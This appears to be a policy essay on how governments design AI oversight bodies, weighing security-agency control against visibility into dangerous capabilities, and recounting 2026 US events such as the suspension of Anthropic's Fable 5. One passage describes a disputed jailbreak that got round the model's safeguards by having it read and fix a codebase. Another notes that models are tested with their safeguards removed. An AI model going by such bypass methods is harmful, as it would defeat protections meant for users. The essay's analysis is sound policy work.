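# Designing Government AI Oversight Bodies: National Security Control and Visibility into Dangerous Capabilities

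## The design problem and the agencies involved

An oversight body for artificial intelligence is an organisation, public or publicly supervised, that examines the most capable AI models and reports on them or restricts their use. The United States, Britain and the European Union each have at least one. These bodies look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. Intelligence and defence agencies ordinarily deal with such threats, but the models are commercial products that private companies build and sell to the public. Whoever designs an oversight body therefore has to decide how much say the security agencies get.

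*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, was published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, on 23 July 2026. Vinh Nguyen had been chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi had been chief AI adviser at the civilian National Institute of Standards and Technology. They were responding to a proposal to supervise AI companies through an industry-funded body like the one that polices American stockbrokers. They pointed out that no examination of a stockbroker has ever produced a finding that was itself a national security asset, but examinations of AI models soon will. If the designers mishandle such findings, the body could become an "intelligence-community subsidiary" without the protections real intelligence agencies have. If they overcorrect to avoid this, capabilities that matter to security go unexamined,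 and the United States may first learn of them from an adversary.

### Models, capabilities and evaluations

A model is the trained program underneath a product such as ChatGPT. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, so the group changes constantly, and a model can drop out of it without being altered. Officials need a more stable definition, and Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, creates the category of "covered frontier model". The order leaves a group of agencies to set the threshold through classified tests of cyber capability.

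A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause large-scale harm. Governments agree on the main dangerous capabilities but disagree about which others to include. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says that CAISI, the American testing centre, concentrates on demonstrable risks, and names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* adds radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of human control over a model, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The classified tests under the American order cover only cyber capability. These differences matter because testers rarely find capabilities they have not looked for, so a body that tests only for hacking will learn almost nothing about biological capabilities,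 however much classified information it holds.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In a cyber evaluation, for instance, testers might connect a model to a mock company network, give it a goal such as reaching a particular file, and record how often it succeeds over many attempts and where it gets stuck. Public models have safeguards, which are the training and filters that make them refuse dangerous requests. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* of May 2026. Otherwise, testers would mostly see refusals and learn little about what the model could do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards.

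Success in such a test is good evidence that the capability exists, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since better instructions or tools might have drawn it out. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed such underestimates among the problems the new institute would have to study, and ruled out declaring any system "safe". Nguyen and colleagues go further, arguing that there is no settled science of frontier assessment and that published results carry unreported uncertainty.

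An evaluation result can still be worth stealing. Suppose testers discover that an unreleased model can take over the controller of a widely used make of water pump. Anyone who reads their report learns that the attack is possible, which model to steal or imitate, and probably which instructions made the attack work. If the model found an unknown software flaw along the way, the report describes that too, and every pump of that make stays exposed until the manufacturer fixes the flaw.

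A test for dangerous capabilities may be as sensitive as its result. To check whether a model could help someone make a weapon, the tester has to write down which steps are hard. The British government argued in 2023 that only governments could run evaluations touching national security, because the work requires access to very sensitive knowledge. Gathering sensitive information in one place makes the security problem worse. Nguyen and colleagues expect that a body with pre-release access (before a model reaches customers or outside partners) to every leading developer's models would become one of the world's "highest-value espionage targets". The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), raised a similar worry about the model details and cyber-threat data that the June order could concentrate in federal systems.

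Much of what an oversight body learns is far less sensitive than a working attack. A coarse rating of a model's hacking ability, for example, gives an attacker little help, and the public has an obvious interest in seeing it. The hard cases are findings that are more detailed than a rating but fall short of a working attack.

### The agencies

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement institute. It was founded in 1901, belongs to the Commerce Department and keeps the country's official time. It is also widely credited with setting national encryption standards, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026).

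CAISI, a unit within NIST, tests AI models. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It works through voluntary agreements with developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Its role is to lead unclassified evaluations, but its agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The Associated Press reports in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that its regular allocation is only $10 million a year.

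The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under the June order, its director, not a civilian official, makes the final decision on which models count as covered frontier models, as the law firm Ropes & Gray noted in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, handles the civilian side of network defense. It issues binding security directives to civilian federal agencies and helps operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, defend themselves.

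The Director of National Intelligence heads the American intelligence community and is the president's principal intelligence adviser. Jay Clayton, a corporate lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, has held the post since August 2026. He also leads the president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. According to the Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's role.

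Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and pre-release access to leading models. It has no regulatory powers, so it can advise a company against releasing a model but cannot stop the release. The institute has a link to the security services through its interim director, Adam Beaumont, who was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. In February 2025 it changed "Safety" in its name to "Security", and the UK government insisted that its work would not change. *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, disagreed and interpreted a new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a turn towards military and security uses of AI.

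The EU AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers of the three testing bodies. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the office, has been able to obtain access to general-purpose models for evaluation, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, summarises these powers. However, a report by the research group Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise these models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

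### Who controls the body, and how much it sees

The dilemma in the Council on Foreign Relations article involves both security control and visibility, which people often treat as one question. Security control is the power of intelligence or defence agencies to decide what an oversight body tests, concludes or publishes. Visibility is how much a government knows, and how early, about what frontier models can do, including models that a company uses only internally.

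National security control is easily confused with visibility into dangerous capabilities because security agencies have cleared staff, secure buildings and some knowledge of what foreign attackers are attempting. An oversight body without that knowledge may test for the wrong things, but it also needs access to the models, which the companies hold. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a company currently grants access at its own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. Putting the NSA in charge of the process does not change these terms. Under the June order, the government merely asks companies for up to 30 days with a model before they share it with other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service identified three possible gaps in this arrangement: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, or the review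 may be too short. Any of these would hamper an intelligence agency as much as a civilian laboratory.

Security agencies can also inform an oversight body without running it. Nguyen and colleagues propose a small, cleared group inside the intelligence community that would share what it knows about threats so that outside evaluators could design sharper tests. The government would not write the tests itself. The TRAINS Taskforce, convened by CAISI, a civilian centre, is already a step in this direction. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, it brings together experts from the NSA and the defence, energy and homeland security departments to work on testing.

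Once control and visibility are separate, there are four possible combinations.

| | Low visibility | High visibility |
|---|---|---|
| **Little security control** | A civilian body without the models, staff or threat information it needs. The EU AI Office risks this if its staffing stays short. | A civilian body with early access and good threat information. UK AISI comes nearest. |
| **Heavy security control** | An intelligence-led review that developers decline to join, or that tests for too little. The voluntary American arrangement could end here. | An intelligence-led review with compulsory access. A bill now before Congress would create one. |

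These placements are rough. UK AISI depends on companies' goodwill for access, and some would move it down a row because of its close links to the security services. The bill is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about training and safety tests, and could generally release a model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

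The lower left-hand box, where security control is high and visibility is low, deserves the most attention. The dilemma is usually stated as a trade-off in which a government accepts more security control and sees more in return, which leaves this box out. Here an intelligence agency decides what the body tests and publishes, outsiders distrust the results, and the dangerous capability still goes unnoticed. Security control might even push a body into this box, if companies that are free to refuse decide to hand over less. The Congressional Research Service noted that participants in the American scheme may gain closer cooperation with defence agencies but also face more probing questions about how they built their models. Whether this deters companies from taking part is an empirical question.

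The claim that a body must accept security control to gain visibility implies that no body can stay for long in the upper right-hand box. That may turn out to be true, but it needs evidence from real institutions. Nguyen and colleagues evidently think the box is reachable, since several of their recommendations, such as contracts that tie funding to model access, are attempts to reach it.

Testing gives a government little visibility into dangerous capabilities if the findings do not reach the people who make decisions. CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model only days before the government restricted it, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that the evaluations had little influence on the decision. It also found that no federal official or company is legally required to heed CAISI.

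### Capture by industry and capture by security agencies

Regulatory capture, in its ordinary sense, happens when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Credit rating is an example. The company that issues a bond pays the agency that rates it, so a strict agency risks losing the customer to a more lenient rival. Nguyen and colleagues call this the closest analogy to AI companies paying for their own evaluators, and note that it undermined public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Rating agencies are private firms, not regulators, but they do the job at issue here, which is telling others how risky something is.

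Security capture occurs when security control makes an oversight body serve the interests of security agencies instead of its wider public purpose. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal research and advocacy organisation, described something close to it to the Associated Press in November 2026. The president had put Clayton on the new AI task force together with the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. Toh argued that such appointments frame model safety as a national security matter, subject to executive discretion and secrecy, and so overshadow the risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. This is a critic's reading, aimed more at an administration than at a single testing body. But the mechanism he describes can work through the choice of questions alone, without anyone falsifying a result.

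Security agencies also want to use these models themselves. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum directing them to work with industry to give their staff broad access to the most advanced models. An agency that wants to use a model's hacking capabilities is poorly placed to judge whether the public should worry about them.

A remedy for one kind of capture may do nothing about the other, or may make it worse. Public funding makes examiners less dependent on the industry they examine but does not reduce a security agency's influence over them. Moving an oversight body into an intelligence agency may shield it from industry lobbyists, but if they gain access to it there, far fewer outsiders will be able to notice. Pressure can also come from elsewhere in government. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff were recently asked to report informally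 to a White House office, and critics of that arrangement fear that the centre's findings will be softened to benefit the technology industry.

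## How US frontier AI review came under security agencies in 2026

Until spring 2026, the US government examined frontier models mainly through CAISI and its voluntary agreements with developers. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and official worry about AI and cybersecurity surged, according to NTD's *Trump Postpones Executive Order on AI*. Anthropic considered the model's hacking abilities too powerful for general release. It gave Mythos only to selected companies, through Project Glasswing, so that they had time to strengthen their defences, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

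Anthropic and the Pentagon were already at odds because the company had refused to let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose". It wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation the government normally keeps for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge has paused the designation while the case continues. The NSA, which is part of Hegseth's department, nevertheless wanted Mythos. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), senior NSA officials argued that without the model they would find it far harder to detect and patch flaws in the Pentagon's systems. The NSA was therefore eager to use the kind of model it would later be put in charge of classifying.

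### The fight over who should review

By early May the White House was weighing a safety review of new models, as Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported. Many of the ideas were old. President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office, would have had companies submit their own test results to the Commerce Department before releasing a model.

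Officials disagreed about which part of the government should review frontier AI. The national cyber director proposed an evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Lawfare thought this made sense because the intelligence agencies have expertise in cybersecurity, but noted that Commerce's CAISI already had a head start. CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that month, but the announcements then disappeared from NIST's website. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described a "knife fight" between Commerce, the intelligence agencies and a pro-industry faction.

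Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May in front of the leaders of five AI companies. The White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar, had spoken to him that morning or the evening before (accounts differ). Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review would slow them down, and that a voluntary scheme would one day become compulsory. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among those who wanted the order signed, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies had urged the president to make testing mandatory.

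Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked draft in full. It would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days. The order Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), citing a source familiar with the talks, credited Sacks with the shorter window and with keeping the scheme voluntary. Otherwise the two versions barely differ. The draft already gave the key decision to the NSA's director and contained the same clause against licensing, word for word. The argument that delayed the order was about the burden on companies, and it left the NSA's role unchanged.

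The cut from 90 days to 30 also affects the examiners. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, noted that companies had recently released six frontier models in three months. At that rate, if every review ran its full length, examiners would have about six models under review at once with a 90-day window and about two with a 30-day window. The shorter window makes the workload manageable for a small staff but gives them a third of the time with each model.

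### What section 3 of the order sets up

Only section 3 of Executive Order 14409 covers review of frontier models. Most of the rest concerns the government's own cyber defences. Section 3 gave the work to the Treasury Secretary, the Director of the NSA and the Director of CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency. They had 60 days, until 1 August, and had to consult the national cyber director, the president's science and technology assistant, and the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST. CAISI, which is part of NIST, does not appear in the text.

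The officials' first task was to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see how the government scored its model.

The NSA's director sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the science assistant, the director of CISA and other Defense Department representatives. NIST has a say in designing the process but isn't on this list, so it has no guaranteed say in the threshold, on which the whole process depends. The wording leaves open who applies the threshold to a particular model, but because the threshold is secret, whoever sets it will probably also have to interpret it.

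The officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property would govern that access. The developer and the government could also choose those partners together.

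Under the White House text, the government's window ends when a company first gives a model to outside users, although news reports often describe it as the 30 days before public release. If a company plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the window opens on 1 September at the earliest and closes when the banks get the model. The banks repair their systems in the month after that. Thirty days is the maximum, so a company that offers five days is still within the framework. If a company uses a model only internally, the window never opens, because the company does not plan to release it.

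Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models. This disclaimer applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers departments already hold under other laws, including export control.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used that power. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 to a restricted group of customers and Fable 5, a version with extra guardrails, to the public. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality,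 it switched off both models for everyone.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, was in this case. The government had learned of it from a partner that CNN identified as Amazon. Sacks said that it gave users something with the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that this had turned up only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

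The letter's legal basis was unusual. It was an "is informed" notice, which lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security privately tell a single company that it needs a licence, effective immediately and without a public rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions that Commerce cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, deals with military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet the letter covered every foreign national. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

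The harder question is whether using a model amounts to exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable receives neither its source code nor its weights, the numbers that make up the model. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. Commerce might respond that users can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers and training another model on them. According to the essay, this argument would probably fail, because the rules already exempt compiled software, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

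Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was somewhat more favorable to the government. He called the legal framework at least plausible on its face, since the regulations define technology broadly enough that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might qualify. But he noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, chose to cooperate rather than sue, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

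On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, around 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 began to return to the public on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to vetted American organisations. Some accounts say the suspension lasted 18 days, which is how long the order was in force, and others say 19, which is about how long the public lost access.

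Lutnick's letter withdrawing the controls said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). A dispute over one jailbreak gave the government a say in how Anthropic releases models it has not yet built. The June order had disclaimed any power to require this, but Commerce obtained it by agreement while the company's best products were switched off.

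In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the suspension before a House committee, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that assessment was CAISI's function. He also confirmed that no interagency review had taken place. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but an "is informed" letter does not need their approval. Asked how the government could get the next company to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the pathway in the June order. Sacks had warned in May that a voluntary review would become compulsory, and Kessler's answer implied that the government could punish companies for staying out.

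### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure. While Anthropic's models were suspended, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied, and the restricted rollout lasted two weeks. The company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to the government picking his customers.

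This time the government made a request instead of issuing an export order. The arrangement resembled the joint choice of trusted partners in section 3, but the framework meant to govern that choice did not yet exist. Nobody had published criteria for approving a partner or a date by which the restriction had to end. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that helping to select partners would let officials favor some companies over others, particularly when combined with a classified benchmark that outsiders could not inspect. Approval is commercially valuable because, for example, a bank on the list can use the new model to find security holes in its own systems weeks before an unlisted rival can.

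In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that, according to a White House official, the framework was complete by the August deadline and talks on next steps were under way. The White House decided to keep the framework secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government should review models with advanced cyber capabilities before release and that some technical details of the tests should be classified, but she objects to also keeping the procedure secret. A developer cannot tell in advance whether the government will want to review its model, what happens when the 30 days run out, or how to contest a decision.

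Kessler's warning strengthens this complaint, because he told companies to follow the pathway in the June order or face the bureau's tools, and weeks later the government classified its details. Companies that take part may well have seen the relevant parts. Everyone else, including customers and most of Congress, has to judge the scheme from the order and how officials treated Anthropic and OpenAI.

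### The end of CAISI's public reports

CAISI had been the part of this system whose work outsiders could read. On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources in reporting that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the order was implemented. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story as a sign of a fight over who reviews powerful models and how much of that work the public sees.

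Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser about the reports. In a press release of 30 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he urged them to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible, arguing that the work helps American companies that develop models and benchmarks. The administration makes the same kind of competitiveness argument for its own policy. In August, other members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

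The pause was reportedly to implement the order. The framework was complete by early August, but three months later CAISI had still not resumed. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the centre had stopped publishing research altogether and had no permanent director, and its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

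The reporting line could help CAISI. According to the Associated Press, some people argue that being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and perhaps more money, which would matter because its budget is so small. But an informal line leaves no record of what the White House asked the staff to change. While CAISI published its reports, outsiders could at least compare them with what officials said about the same models. Without the reports, outsiders would be unable to tell whether a finding had been softened.

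### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would lead a new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). A few days earlier, the heads of leading AI companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. None of these members comes from the Commerce Department, which houses both CAISI and the bureau that suspended Anthropic's models. The group reports to Trump and his chief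 of staff, Susie Wiles.

The Force coordinates policy and does not test models. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal's description of the charter, reports that the Force must review AI risks and the existing ways of reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. It must also recommend how to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", which suggests more use of tools like export control and less interest in asking Congress for a new law. Clayton must also develop plans for responding to "SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. Trump said that the Force would also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Its report is due within 120 days, which means about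 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement.

On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, under a memorandum dated 13 October. The task force will be the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. It includes representatives of the FBI and the department's National Security Division and will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to the National Law Review (2026). If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before opening an investigation or bringing charges in such a case. Its stated aims are to protect American AI from misuse by foreign states and criminals and to support innovation without burdensome regulation. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes a statement in which Attorney General Todd Blanche described it as a way to work in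 partnership with Clayton.

### The administration's case

The administration says these changes defend against an urgent threat while burdening American companies as little as possible. According to the June order, advanced AI strengthens the country but raises "new national security considerations" that agencies must handle together. In the order, the administration also promises to work with industry to get the best and most secure technology to defenders quickly.

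On this view, the parts of the order fit together well. A model that can find unknown software flaws could greatly help both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. Early access lets the NSA learn what a new model can do. Trusted partners then receive it before the public and use it to find flaws in their own systems. A clearinghouse led by the Treasury, with the NSA and CISA, checks reported flaws and prioritizes patches. CISA also has to help smaller operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain these tools. Many of the flaws the model could exploit should be fixed by the time criminals can use it. The NSA and CISA already do this kind of work, and few people would ask a measurement institute to run it.

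The case for keeping the scheme voluntary rests on speed. Trump cited the US lead over China as his reason for postponing the May draft, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Kessler told Congress that more regulation does not automatically mean more national security. Companies release new models every few weeks, so a licensing system might be out of date before officials finished writing it.

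The defensive argument is good for cyber capabilities and justifies a large role for the NSA. It does not justify leaving NIST out of the consultation on the threshold, when CAISI had already completed dozens of evaluations, or making CAISI stop publishing. The argument from speed is harder to reconcile with what happened in June, when the Commerce Department used a binding export-control letter, with no published criteria for AI models, to force a leading American model off the market for almost three weeks. A statutory process with a deadline might have harmed Anthropic less. The company asked for such a process in its statement and accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

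### How much control, and how much visibility

Security agencies have firm formal control over American frontier AI review. The NSA's director sets the threshold, the tests and the framework are secret, and the head of the intelligence community leads the group that will recommend what comes next. However, the interventions that outsiders could see came from elsewhere in the government. Lutnick, a civilian cabinet secretary, signed the letter that suspended Anthropic's models, and the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that the administration's AI team was "taking shape on the fly", with Sacks stepping back and a wider group of officials gaining influence.

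Security control in 2026 has therefore meant both a formal role for the NSA and political appointees using national security powers at their own discretion. The appointees' discretion may be the greater danger to trust, because an intelligence agency at least has established procedures for weighing evidence, whereas the Anthropic letter went out without even the interagency review that an ordinary licence application receives.

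The government's visibility into dangerous capabilities has grown less than its control. Section 3 covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the NSA's threshold. CAISI could still test such a model under its separate agreements, but with a small staff and, for now, without telling the public what it found. The 30-day window also doesn't cover models that a company keeps for its own use.

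On cyber capabilities, the government probably sees more than a voluntary review would suggest. Since June, a developer that declines to take part risks an export order, and Anthropic has promised to work with officials on future releases. But this pressure makes companies participate more readily than it makes them candid, because a company that fears a sudden suspension has a reason to submit its models and also a reason not to volunteer anything about their weaknesses. The examiners have no legal power to demand what companies withhold.

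The Fable 5 episode is the best available evidence of how well the government could detect dangerous capabilities, and it is not encouraging. Anthropic says that in the weeks before the launch it worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. Officials learned of the jailbreak from Amazon after the model was on sale. If the flaw was as serious as Sacks claimed, the government's pre-release testing had missed it. If Anthropic was right that it was trivial, officials misjudged a finding that competent testers could have checked against other public models in a few days. Giving the NSA authority over the threshold does not fix either failure, since both came from weak testing or poor use of its results.

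## How security control can cost an oversight body its legitimacy

An oversight body can assess a model correctly and still fail, because its findings matter only if others act on them. A company has to delay a release, a legislature has to approve funding, and a foreign regulator has to decide whether to rely on the body's tests or run its own. They are more likely to act on the findings if they accept that the body has the right to judge and judges fairly.

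The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished the legitimacy an institution earns by letting people take part in decisions from the legitimacy it earns through good results. Vivien Schmidt later added a third source, a fair and open procedure. Strength in one source can make up for weakness in another. Nobody elects air accident investigators, but people trust them because their reports are thorough and flying is safe.

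A body that looks for dangerous AI capabilities can't rely on its results for legitimacy as much as most agencies can, because when a year passes without a disaster, outsiders can't tell whether the body prevented one or there was never any danger. Its legitimacy therefore depends more on participation and procedure, which security control tends to weaken.

Two recent papers offer further criteria for a fair procedure. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) asks whether an arrangement gives public reasons that the people subject to it could reasonably accept. He also borrows three conditions of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: others can observe what an institution does, the institution has to justify itself before a competent forum, and that forum can impose consequences. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), which is about decisions made by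 AI systems, adds that a decision without a comprehensible justification looks arbitrary even when it is correct. This applies equally to secret decisions by officials.

### From advice to capture

Security capture can result from a series of reasonable decisions, without anyone planning it. Suppose a civilian body with thirty testers is about to examine a new model.

An oversight body's testers don't know what foreign hackers are currently attempting, so an intelligence agency briefs them and lends them six people with security clearances, which makes the tests better. In the 1970s, the NSA changed some internal tables in the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that NIST was preparing, and did not explain why. Outsiders suspected sabotage. Years later, academic researchers discovered a new way of attacking ciphers and realised that the changes had protected the standard against it. Steven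 Lipner of Microsoft recounted this episode for a 2014 review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*. But the NSA had also argued for a shorter key, which did weaken the cipher. For years, outsiders could not tell the NSA's excellent advice from its harmful advice.

An oversight body loses little legitimacy with anyone by taking this kind of advice, as long as its own staff can judge it. If they can't, the agency gradually starts choosing the tests. The six people on loan understand the threats, so they write the cyber tests. When time runs short, the body drops the tests that none of them is asking for. This damages participation, because companies, other agencies and outside scientists no longer have a say in what counts as dangerous. Companies are likely to notice first, since the choice of tests affects whose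 products are delayed. The June order formalizes this transfer by letting the NSA's director set the threshold for covered models.

Classification damages the body's procedural legitimacy. A test based on intelligence about a foreign hacking group reveals what the agency knows about the group, so the agency classifies the test, then the score, and then the explanation of the score. A company whose model exceeds the threshold cannot point out a mistake in a test it has never seen. A few legislators may receive a secret briefing, but they can't discuss it with their constituents or most of their colleagues. Bovens' other two conditions are hard to meet without information, because a forum cannot question or penalise what it does not know about.

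Rost discusses *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The company kept its method secret. The court let judges keep using the score, but required written warnings about its limitations and barred judges from treating it as the determining factor in a sentence. An oversight body that restricted a model based only on a classified score would give that score the weight the court refused to give COMPAS.

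Risks outside the security agency's mission go untested. Staff on loan from the agency don't check whether the model rejects job applicants with foreign names, because that isn't their job. The test plan omits effects on employment and privacy for the same reason. This makes the results less useful, mainly to the public. Nguyen and colleagues predict that people will not trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear.

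A laboratory that tests models for hacking skills can reasonably leave unemployment to others, just as a nuclear inspectorate can ignore electricity prices without losing its standing, provided that another public body has the access and money to study what it leaves out. Few public bodies anywhere see models before release. Neglecting privacy is harder to defend, because collecting communications is part of an intelligence agency's job. If a model is unusually good at picking individuals out of millions of messages, the agency may value an ability that a privacy regulator would consider dangerous.

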